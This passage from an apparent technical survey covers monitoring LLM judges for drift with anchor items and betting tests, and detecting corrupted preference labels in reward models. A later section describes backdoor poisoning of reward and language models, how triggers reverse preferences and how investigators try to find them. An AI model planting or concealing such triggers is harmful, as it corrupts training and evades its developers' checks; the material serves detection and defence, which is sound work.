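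The effects of editing a judge's prompt vary widely. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports a case in which three versions of the judge gave the same eight saved outputs average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording a prompt moved about 30 percent of scores by one point, but in 439 of 495 cases it did not change whether the judge matched the human score.

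The parser, the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply, can also cause a shift. If a new model version formats its replies differently, the parser may fail and substitute a default verdict. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated before giving a verdict, and the code recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as "A". Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. The team had not saved the raw replies or a count of the parsing failures, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from the parser.

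### A frozen set of answers

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the re-scoring of old answers into a continuous test. In its setting, a company monitors a chatbot with two judges. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample (30 percent in the main experiments). A *system alarm* sounds when there is enough evidence that answer quality for some topic and criterion has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level on a 0-to-1 scale. This alarm treats the strong judge's scores as correct, so it can go off when that judge becomes stricter, even if the chatbot has not gotten worse.

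To check the strong judge, Li sets aside *anchor items*, which are answers with fixed human scores, before monitoring starts. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth answer in the live stream, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the program subtracts the human score from the judge's. If the judge gives 0.6 to an anchor that people scored 0.8, the gap is −0.2. The test compares these gaps with the judge's average gap at the start, so a judge that has always scored slightly higher than people doesn't set off the alarm.

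The gap depends on the anchor, its human score and the judge. The anchors are saved answers, so they stay the same even if the chatbot gets worse. Since the human scores are fixed too, only a change in the judge can cause a lasting shift in the average gap. "The judge" includes its prompt, settings and parser, and the anchors test all of these only if they are scored with the same code as the live answers. A developer who re-scores anchors with a separate script could miss a bug in the main scoring code.

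### Betting that the judge has changed

A few low gaps could mean a stricter judge or an unlucky draw of anchors. Li weighs the evidence with a betting process, which works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the judge has become stricter. The program first rescales each gap to run from 0 to 1, by adding 1 and halving the result. If *g* is the rescaled gap, *q* is its average at the start and λ is the size of the bet, each anchor score multiplies the gambler's wealth by

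$$1 + \lambda\,(q - g)$$

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and λ is 1. The gap of −0.2 becomes a *g* of 0.4, and the gambler's wealth grows by 10 percent. If the judge had instead scored that anchor 0.9, *g* would be 0.55 and the gambler would lose 5 percent. While the judge stays the same, *g* averages 0.5 and the bets are fair. If a new prompt lowers the judge's scores by 0.15 on average, the gambler gains an average of 7.5 percent per bet.

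A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each scoring criterion has its own pair of gamblers, so there are ten gamblers for five criteria. The program sets each bet using only earlier anchor scores, so the bets grow as evidence of a change builds up, and it limits the bets so that no gambler's wealth can fall below zero. The *anchor alarm* sounds when any gambler reaches 100 dollars.

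A developer can check the gamblers' wealth after every score without raising the false-alarm rate. Suppose a gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars. In a fair game, no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average final wealth above the one dollar they started with. If the gambler reaches 100 dollars with probability *p*, that average is at least 100*p*, so *p* can be at most 1 percent. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the run lasts. With ten gamblers, the chance that an unchanged judge ever sets off the alarm is at most 10 percent. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

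An ordinary z-test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, but each repeat adds another chance of one. Li describes repeating such a test over a rolling window of recent scores as standard industry practice. On Li's anchor data, this practice raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3 percent for the betting test.

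Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, which is related to the cumulative-sum test for annotators, after setting its threshold on 60 streams with no change. Its false-alarm rate was 8 percent, but it detected a subtle change of judge in only 8 percent of runs, compared with 97 percent for the betting test.

The 10 percent guarantee requires an exact value for *q*. Li has one because the experiments reuse saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores usually vary a little from call to call, so a developer would have to estimate *q* by scoring the anchors repeatedly. A small error in the estimate makes the bets slightly unfair, which could cause a false alarm over a long enough run.

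A long healthy record may also slow the test down, because Li's formula sets the bets from averages of past scores. If those averages cover the whole record, 100 scores from a changed judge would make up 63 percent of the data after 60 healthy scores (as in Li's experiments), but less than 2 percent after 6,000. A developer could restart the test every month, but each restart would bring a new 10 percent risk of a false alarm.

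### Two alarms and three verdicts

A stricter judge lowers the scores of live answers as well as anchors, so it can set off both alarms. Li therefore gives the anchor alarm some extra time, called the *guard window*, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither alarm sounds.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm sounds on its own, before the system alarm, or within the guard window after it.
- **System:** the system alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm has not sounded by the end of the guard window.

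If both alarms sound in time, the verdict is "judge", because the system alarm relied on scores from a judge that has changed. The chatbot may also have become worse, but the company can't find out until it recalibrates the judge.

Li proves that if only the chatbot changes, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most 10 percent, because this happens only if the anchor alarm sounds falsely. No such limit applies to the opposite mistake of blaming the chatbot when the judge has changed. In that case, the verdict depends on which alarm sounds first, and the system alarm will sound first if there are too few anchor scores. Li claims in the conclusion that this mistake is guaranteed to be rare, but the proofs do not support this and one of Li's experiments contradicts it.

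### What the trials found

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human scores. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants scored on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries scored on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced this judge partway through the stream. It was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by at most 0.072 on any criterion. The number of runs in which the method detected this real version change depended heavily on the anchors:

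| Anchor items | One anchor scored every | Caught, HelpSteer2 | Caught, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Li increased the number of anchors and the frequency of scoring together, so the table doesn't show which matters more. Frequency probably explains most of the difference. With 200 anchors on HelpSteer2, the median detection came 498 items after the change, when the new judge had scored about 100 anchors. With one anchor every 20 items, the new judge scored only 45 anchors before the stream ended.

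The system alarm never led to a wrong verdict in this experiment, partly because it responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A lenient judge could also hide a real decline in the chatbot, so a company should not be reassured when a version change raises scores.

For a better test of the verdicts, Li kept the same model as judge but made it stricter, telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided. On HelpSteer2, this lowered average scores on four of the five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. With 200 anchors and a guard window of 300 items, the method reached the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs. With a 50-item window, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 runs, compared with 10 for the 300-item window. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further and the anchors revealed the change sooner,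 the method reached the correct verdict in all 120 runs with the 300-item window.

In half of these 120 runs, Li had also made the chatbot worse, but "judge" still counts as the correct verdict under the rule. A company that took that verdict to mean the chatbot had not gotten worse would miss those declines.

The method fails badly with too few anchors. Li simulated a judge that suddenly scored everything about 0.25 lower, using 50 anchors, one scored every 20 items, and a guard window of 50. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The strong judge was scoring 30 percent of live answers, so the system alarm received about six times as many lowered scores as the anchor alarm and went off roughly 300 items earlier. With 200 anchors, one scored every five items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60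 HelpSteer2 runs. A company that scores more of its chatbot's live answers therefore has to score anchors more often too, or a change in the judge will look even more like a decline in the chatbot.

The main configuration cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score every answer. When only the chatbot became worse, the method correctly attributed the decline to the chatbot in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. The results are encouraging, but the 60 runs in each condition are reshuffled samples of the same items, and only two of the judge changes were real. The runs show how reliably the method detects those two changes, but they don't establish how well it would handle future model updates.

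### Changes that the average hides

Li's test measures only the average gap. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three changes that can occur when a new version replaces a judge: the new version may score everything higher or lower, rank items differently, or stop telling them apart. They tested three pairs of open models on machine learning research proposals, and each pair mainly showed a different change.

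Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which a developer could largely correct by adjusting the scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could make their scores match. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score after writing a different, specific assessment of each one. It was also more lenient on average than its predecessor, so a test of the average could have caught the change, but the result would have pointed to recalibration even though the scores no longer carried much information.

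Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge takes over, with three checks in order. If more than half the scores fall on one value, they recommend not using the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than the old judge's usual variation, the developer should re-score the existing items or keep the old version. If only the average has moved, the developer should recalibrate. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but in an independent test on two later pairs of commercial models, the rule classified both as shifts in the average alone. The audit has to use material from the task at hand, since the same Mistral model could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code.

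A developer who has saved the old judge's scores can use a simpler check and compare old and new scores on the same items. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest change, a drop of 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. Comparing each essay's new score with its old one removes most of the variation caused by differences between essays, and a single planned test also needs less evidence than one that allows a check after every score.

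This comparison needs no human labels, and detection in Li's method hardly depends on them either. The human scores stay the same when the judge changes, so they cancel out of the shift in the average gap. After an alarm, the labels can show whether the new judge is closer to human judgment than the old one.

### When the human labels grow old

Suppose people scored the anchors a year ago, when they liked disclaimers, but now find them annoying. If the judge hasn't changed, the anchor test raises no alarm, even though the judge is out of date. If the developer updates the judge to match the new preference, the test raises an alarm, and the improved judge scores worse against the old labels. The anchor test shows that the judge has changed, but the developer needs to know what people want now to decide whether the change is a fault.

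A label can be unreliable even when it is only a few weeks old. When the Duke researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study scored the same idea twice, their overall ratings had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 is perfect repetition. Using several raters per anchor would make each label more consistent. People's standards also depend on what they have already seen. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and suggests that people may need to grade again when a system's outputs change.

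Netflix checks its AI judge against new labels each week instead of a fixed set of test items. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge, which checks short explanations of why a film might suit a viewer. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 new explanations, and the majority verdict becomes the reference. An alert goes out if the judge's agreement with the reference is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The limit loosens when the week's material is hard and the raters disagree more, though a standard deviation based on only a few raters is rough. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so Netflix has not yet seen the alert work in live use.

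Fresh human labels can reveal a problem that fixed anchors miss. An unchanged judge can lose agreement with human judgment because it starts to receive different kinds of cases (*PromptOps*, 2026). But if the judge and this week's raters disagree more than before, either may have changed. To find out which, a developer can ask the raters to label some old anchors as well. If their labels have changed and the judge's scores have not, the cause is on the human side, either careless rating or a new preference.

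### Leaked anchors and changes in one topic

Anchors also lose value if the judge learns them. HelpSteer2 is public, so a provider might train its next model on the human scores. The new judge would then closely match the human scores on the anchors without being any better at judging new answers. Tuning the judge's prompt on the anchors would have a similar effect.

In Zhang and Yang's study, Qwen 3.6 recognised 29 percent of the proposals, compared with 12 percent for Qwen 3.5. The two versions' scores differed more on recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause. Sunkavalli gave each judge the opening of an essay to see whether it could continue with the original text, and found no sign of memorisation. The safest anchors are private ones that the developer replaces gradually, scoring both the old and new sets for a while.

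The choice of anchors can also distort the measured size of a shift. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's specially chosen anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader pool. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, giving 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool.

A change confined to one topic is harder to detect because Li pools the anchors from all topics. Suppose a judge becomes stricter only about medical answers, which make up a tenth of the anchors. The average gap then moves a tenth as much as it would if the judge had become stricter about everything. The number of scores needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shift, so detection takes about 100 times as many. Testing each of ten topics separately would reduce this to about 15 times as many, even with a higher alarm threshold to allow for the extra tests.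 A developer who worries about medical answers should therefore include extra medical anchors from the start.

### A stable judge can still be wrong

If the anchor items never trigger an alarm, that shows only that the judge is consistent with its own past verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured whether a judge repeated its verdict when shown the same pair of answers again, and whether it favoured an answer because of its position.

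The most consistent judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It also chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, although every answer appeared equally often in both positions. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest judges, had almost no position bias, so these results justify checking each judge but not distrusting all of them.

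Li's test, like repeated items for annotators, would not catch this kind of constant bias. A developer can look for it before training by showing the judge each anchor pair in both orders. The size of the starting gap is also informative, but a developer who looks only at later changes will miss it.

### From monitoring a product to training a policy

Li demonstrated the method for monitoring a finished product, where a judge can have serious flaws and still be useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that detecting whether a model has changed mainly requires a judge that treats both versions alike, though it will miss changes in its blind spots. When a judge is used in training, its blind spots affect what the policy learns.

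Running the judge on one's own machines with fixed weights is the simplest way to prevent silent updates by a provider. Fixed test items are still useful in that setup because they can reveal an altered prompt or a broken parser. If the judge runs on a provider's servers, checking whether it agrees with other judges is a weak substitute for fixed test items, since one update may affect all the judges.

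Li's system alarm is of little use during training. The policy changes constantly and the developer hopes its scores will rise, so a judge that has become more lenient looks like progress. The anchor alarm still works because it responds to changes in either direction and doesn't depend on the policy's answers.

This is no longer true when the policy acts as its own judge, as in DeepSeek-V4. Every training update then changes the judge as well, so an anchor alarm is expected and doesn't indicate a fault. The developer would have to check whether the judge's agreement with the human labels is falling, which makes the quality of those labels much more important.

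Training also changes which judge failures matter. Many methods generate several answers to a prompt and reward each according to how far it scores above the group's average. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, the average also rises by 0.1 and the policy learns the same thing as before. If the judge's ranking of the answers changes, the policy learns to favor the wrong ones. The policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often such ties occur.

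For this kind of training, the anchors should include several answers to each prompt, and the developer should track how often the judge ranks them as it used to. Li's betting process can track this because it works for any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits. The average score still matters if the developer combines the judge's scores with other rewards or compares them with a fixed pass mark.

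The delay before detection looks manageable. In Li's tests, the alarm typically caught the stricter prompt after the judge had scored about 74 HelpSteer2 anchors, and the new model version after about 100. If a developer scored 20 anchors at every training step, the alarm would catch these changes after about four or five steps. By then the policy would have trained on the altered scores. To undo this, the developer would need a saved copy of the policy from before the change, and the gamblers' record of wealth shows only roughly when the change happened.

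The anchors must also stay relevant to the policy's outputs, because accuracy on a fixed benchmark does not guarantee a sound reward during training (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026).

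## Detecting corrupted labels inside a reward model

A reward model with frozen weights always gives the same answer the same score, so the anchor test for AI judges would never flag it. Its faults usually come from its training labels and are present from the first day of use. To find them, a developer has to look for signs of bad training data in the finished model.

Random label errors mostly narrow the gaps between a reward model's scores, but if the errors follow a pattern, the model learns it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that a reward model can also memorise errors, and that ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement than clear ones.

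### Why held-out accuracy is a weak alarm

Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy is the share of these in which the model scores the "chosen" answer higher. It ignores the reward margin, which is the gap between the two scores, so a margin that shrinks from 1.2 to 0.1 leaves accuracy unchanged.

If the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, a patterned error may not lower test accuracy. Suppose an import script reverses every medical comparison, a tenth of the dataset, before the developer sets the test pairs aside. With correct labels, the reward model would have matched 70 percent of the test labels on every topic. Now it learns to score the worse medical answer higher, which usually agrees with the reversed test labels, so its measured accuracy is still 70 percent. Against correct test labels, its accuracy would be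 30 percent on medical pairs, but its overall accuracy would only fall to 66 percent.

Random errors in the test labels lower measured accuracy. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 70 percent of the time will appear to be right 66 percent of the time. But the developer may conclude that the comparisons are hard, since a modest score is not unusual. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63 percent of the time.

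### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who also ran the choice-blindness experiment on annotators, measured how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate before anyone would notice the corruption. He made five versions of the HH-RLHF training set, which has 160,800 pairs, by randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs. On each version he trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters), using five random seeds, and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters), using three. He tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, whose labels he left unchanged.

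The smaller model's results show how little accuracy reveals:

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the preference differs from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

When half the labels are swapped, the model can learn nothing from them and its accuracy falls to chance. When 10 percent are swapped, accuracy barely changes, because about 6 percent of test pairs go from right to wrong and 5 percent go from wrong to right. The swaps don't account for all of these changes, since two clean models trained from different seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

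The reward margin is much more sensitive. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3 percent of labels halves DeBERTa's average margin, while Gemma's halves at 32.6 percent. A model whose scores exactly matched the probabilities in its labels would lose half its margin by the time a quarter of the labels were swapped. Gemma kept more than half its margin at that point, so the margin also depends on the model and its training, and an alarm threshold set for one reward model may not suit another.

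As the labels became less informative, the smaller model relied more on length. Even with half the labels swapped, longer answers tended to rank higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). The share of test pairs it got right with high confidence fell from 39 percent to almost none, but confident errors did not increase.

Wu then swapped 30 percent of the labels, choosing the pairs by their margins. Most of the signal survived when he swapped the pairs with the largest margins, but both architectures lost nearly all of it when he swapped the close calls. DeBERTa's preferences differed from the clean model's on 40 percent of test pairs after the close calls were swapped, compared with 23 percent after the clear pairs were swapped. The difference is surprising because a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient. Wu suggests that close calls contribute disproportionately to what a reward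 model learns, but the experiment does not test that explanation. If the result holds for larger models, it is worrying because annotators are also least consistent on close calls.

The last part of the experiment used the reward models to select answers, a method called best-of-n. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 answers. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from groups of up to 64, and the clean reward model scored the selected answers. Selecting with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on half-swapped labels was no better than choosing at random. Because the clean model also did the scoring, the difference measures lost agreement with that model rather than lost quality as judged by people.

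Every reward model, including the one that had learned nothing, gave its own picks higher scores as the groups grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, and it would appear with any scores. For example, the highest of four random draws from a normal distribution averages about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 64 averages about 2.3 above. A rising reward during selection is therefore no evidence that the labels were sound. Even with a sound reward model, scores can rise while the policy exploits it.

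### Tests that do find the corruption

The developer can detect the corruption by comparing the suspect model with a clean one, pair by pair. McNemar's test does this by setting aside the pairs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the two models are equally good, each should be right on about half of the remaining pairs. With 10 percent of labels swapped, Wu's figures imply that about 967 of the 8,552 test pairs remain, of which the clean model gets roughly 522 right and the corrupted one 445. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. The test detected 10 percent corruption in 64 percent of Wu's comparisons, and corruption of 20 percent or more in all of them. A related test that pools five models trained with different seeds detected corruption at every level.

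Both tests need a reward model known to come from clean labels, which developers rarely have. They also show only that two models differ, and a change in training settings could have the same effect. A developer who has tracked where labels came from can make a partial substitute by retraining the reward model without one vendor's labels and testing both versions on pairs that experts have checked. If the retrained model does better, that vendor is the likely source of the problem. This requires an extra training run per vendor, which is practical for a small reward model.

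Other methods try to find individual wrong labels without a clean reference. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, describes a method that trains eight reward models on the suspect dataset and averages their margins. It then removes or reverses the labels with the smallest margins, which include those the models disagree with. The experiments tried treating 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the labels and used whichever share gave the best result, but a developer would have to guess the share. The method also fails on the reversed medical labels, because all eight models would learn the reversal and give those labels large margins.

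An outside reward model avoids that problem if it was trained on different data. *Clean First, Align Later* also describes a vote among several public reward models, in which a model disagrees with a label if it scores the rejected answer higher. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked popular datasets with a single independent model and found a noticeable number of such disagreements, but fewer for code, where missing features and syntax errors make the better answer easier to recognise. A disagreement is a reason to recheck the label, but it doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

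### The UltraFeedback bug

UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 63,000 prompts, contained a scoring error that people found by reading the data. GPT-4 had rated several answers to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and had also written a critique of each answer with an overall score. Zephyr's developers used the overall score to pick the "chosen" answer for their popular open chatbot.

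In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring ones were poor. They then displayed the critiques beside the scores and found harsh ones next to scores of 10. According to the bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), answers given the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, often 10.

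A critique and a score record the same judgment, so a mismatch between them can signal an error. Argilla's staff automated the check with a program that classifies text as positive or negative. It classified the critiques of about 1,800 answers with a score of 10 as negative. The program was unreliable, though, and classified one critique as positive with high confidence even though it complained that the answer contained no output. A simpler sign of a problem was the correlation between scores and how positive the critiques were, which was positive over most of the dataset but −0.6 among the roughly 10,000 chosen answers with scores of 9 or more.

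Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, or 3 percent of the dataset. Most of these preferences were probably reversed, though in some cases the other answers may have been just as bad. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* also reports that averaging the four ratings, instead of using the overall score, changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 prompts, nearly half the dataset. Wu attributes this change to the bug, but the two scoring rules would often disagree even without it. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing several ratings to one verdict requires a value judgment when helpfulness and safety conflict, so a different verdict is not always a correction.

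Argilla trained a new model, Notus, on the averaged ratings with Zephyr's recipe. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, Notus won 91.4 percent of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6 percent. On MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. Replacing almost half the chosen answers had barely changed the scores, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks would have had little reason to inspect the labels.

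### Measuring what a reward model rewards

A patterned error should change which qualities earn a high score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measure this with what they call *feature imprint*. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each dialogue in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might learn to reward by accident. They then fitted the equation

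$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \text{error}$$

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for a dialogue, α is a baseline for its prompt, and *t*(τ) is 1 if the dialogue has feature τ and 0 otherwise. The imprint β<sub>τ</sub> is the number of points the feature adds to the reward when all other features are equal.

The team compared two versions of an open reward model, before and after its developers added HH-RLHF to its training data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which is roughly what a developer would want from such a dataset. A developer could repeat this measurement after each new batch of labels to detect unwanted changes. If the imprint of eloquence doubled after a new vendor's first delivery, the developer would know that something had changed and what to look for.

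The second measure, *alignment resistance*, is the share of the dataset's own pairs on which the trained model still scores the rejected answer higher. It was 26 percent, including 8 percent that the earlier version had ranked as the annotators did. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 86 percent of the pairs that both versions ranked as the annotators did, but on only 34 percent of those that both ranked the other way. Many of the resisted labels may therefore be mistakes, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may judge helpfulness by a similar standard that differs from the annotators'. Revel and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and note that many of the paired answers are hard to tell apart.

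The team had a small model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different style. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74 to 71 percent. Tone was the only significant factor. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13 percent when the chosen answer became less positive, and by about as much when the rejected answer became more positive.

SEAL can find only patterns that someone has listed, and its feature labels vary with the language model that assigns them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests a suspected bias more directly. It creates pairs of answers that differ in the suspect feature, compares the reward model's choices with people's, and looks for the source of any mismatch in the training data.

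### Looking at internal features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for problems in the reward model's internal activity. Each number in a layer of a neural network usually helps represent many concepts. The paper therefore uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that re-expresses the layer as 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

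The researchers created pairs on which a reward model changed its preference for a bad reason. They reworded the answers without changing their meaning, added a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one, or inserted a trigger word into the prompt of a deliberately poisoned model. For each pair, they calculated how much every feature differed between the two answers, and trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from ordinary ones. These are its accuracies on HH-RLHF, with and without the autoencoder:

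| Alteration | Raw activity | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added warning and praise | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Trigger word (poisoned model) | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| Rewording by a different language model | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added phrases of a new kind | 54.9% | 83.1% |

The classifier saw no examples of the last two alterations in training, and its accuracy was lower on both. But with the new phrases, it still ranked an altered pair above an ordinary one 97.5 percent of the time, which suggests that it could tell them apart and that the cut-off needed adjusting. For rewordings by another model, the figure was 89.6 percent. Neither figure measures how well the classifier would detect a kind of alteration its developers had not imagined.

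False alarms would also limit its use. If the detector correctly classified 95 percent of both altered and ordinary pairs, and one pair in a hundred were altered, only about 16 percent of its alarms would be real. The detector also flags unstable verdicts by a finished reward model but doesn't identify the labels that caused them. A developer could use it to decide which verdicts to send to a human, and then look for training pairs that activate the same features.

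### Deliberate poisoning

Someone who corrupts labels on purpose can choose where the errors fall. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger appears, such as a particular word. Ordinary test pairs do not contain the trigger, so accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor. In the autoencoder study, the reward model trained on data with 10 percent poisoned examples agreed with the labels on 73.9 percent of unaltered pairs, the highest of the four models tested. With the trigger in the prompt, it reversed 92.5 percent of the preferences it had gotten right.

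The researchers suppressed the 200 internal features that the trigger activated most. This restored the correct preference in 95 percent of triggered pairs and kept it correct in 96 percent of ordinary pairs. But they found those features by using the trigger, which they already knew.

Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover their triggers. It assumed that the investigator has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found the planted one. They instead found other inputs that produced the same behaviour, as they might also do in an unpoisoned model.

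Trying about 24,000 candidate words and ranking them by their effect found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. This success was partly guaranteed, because the team had put the real trigger on the list. A trigger that is a topic or a writing style may not be on any list. No method reliably found every backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues noticed that poisoned models often became easier to prompt into harmful behaviour in general. Unusual susceptibility is therefore a reason for suspicion even when the trigger is unknown.

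These were language models rather than reward models. A developer who suspects that a reward model learned from corrupted labels is usually better placed, because they still have the training labels. If they recorded who supplied each label, they can search for words or topics on which one supplier's labels differ from everyone else's.

### Losses that tolerate noise

Another approach accepts that some labels are wrong and changes the training loss so that they do less harm. The best-known version assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the same correction works for a reward model's loss:

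$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the Rayleigh example, the loss was 0.26 for the correct label and 1.46 for the reversed one. If ε is 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.14 and 1.86. Four labels in five are correct, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.14) + 0.2 × 1.86 = 0.26, the same loss that clean labels would have given. The correction works only on average, and each label now has a larger effect in either direction, so training is noisier. As ε approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the method stops working.

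The developer has to supply the flip rate ε. *DrEM* (2026) applies a similar correction to video recommendations, with a separate flip rate for each pair, and proves that the correction recovers the clean loss when the estimated rates are exactly right. Errors in the estimates leave some of the bias in place.

*Symmetric* losses avoid the need for an estimate. With these, the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse always add up to the same constant *C*. If ℓ is the loss for the correct label, the average loss under random flips is

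$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,(C-\ell) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon C$$

As long as ε is below one half, whatever minimises ℓ also minimises this average. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this for preference data. The usual Bradley-Terry loss is not symmetric. The drawback of common symmetric losses is that a model trained with them can learn which answer is better without learning by how much.

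All these guarantees assume that label errors don't depend on content, and structured errors break that assumption. In the dataset where every medical label is reversed and all the others are correct, the overall error rate is 10 percent, so a developer might set ε to 0.1. But the error rate for medical pairs is 100 percent, and when the model is undecided about one, the corrected loss pushes it towards the wrong answer 25 percent more strongly than the ordinary loss does. A symmetric loss also fails, because it works only if fewer than half the labels are wrong for each kind of pair, and a low overall error rate doesn't ensure that. Less extreme patterns cause problems too. If tired annotators increasingly prefer longer answers, their errors all favour the longer answer, and no single flip rate describes them.

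*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less weight. In one UltraFeedback example, the task was to give a single number naming a category. The chosen answer gave the right number but continued with a long list of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was correct. The label conflicted with a pattern that most of the data supported. If the errors themselves formed the pattern, as with the medical labels, the method would treat them as correct.

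Noise-tolerant training can delay the discovery of a fault, because the reward model keeps working while the source gets worse. A developer can reduce this risk by recording which labels the training method flags as doubtful and counting them by source. If the method flags 5 percent of one vendor's labels and 30 percent of another's on similar material, the second vendor is worth investigating. The comparison is informative only if the two vendors do not make the same mistakes.

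## Errors that several sources share or make only in combination

A *shared error* is an error that several sources make on the same items. Comparing those sources cannot reveal it because they all agree, and that agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

### What a panel of correlated judges is worth

Suppose *k* judges score an answer and a developer averages their scores. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

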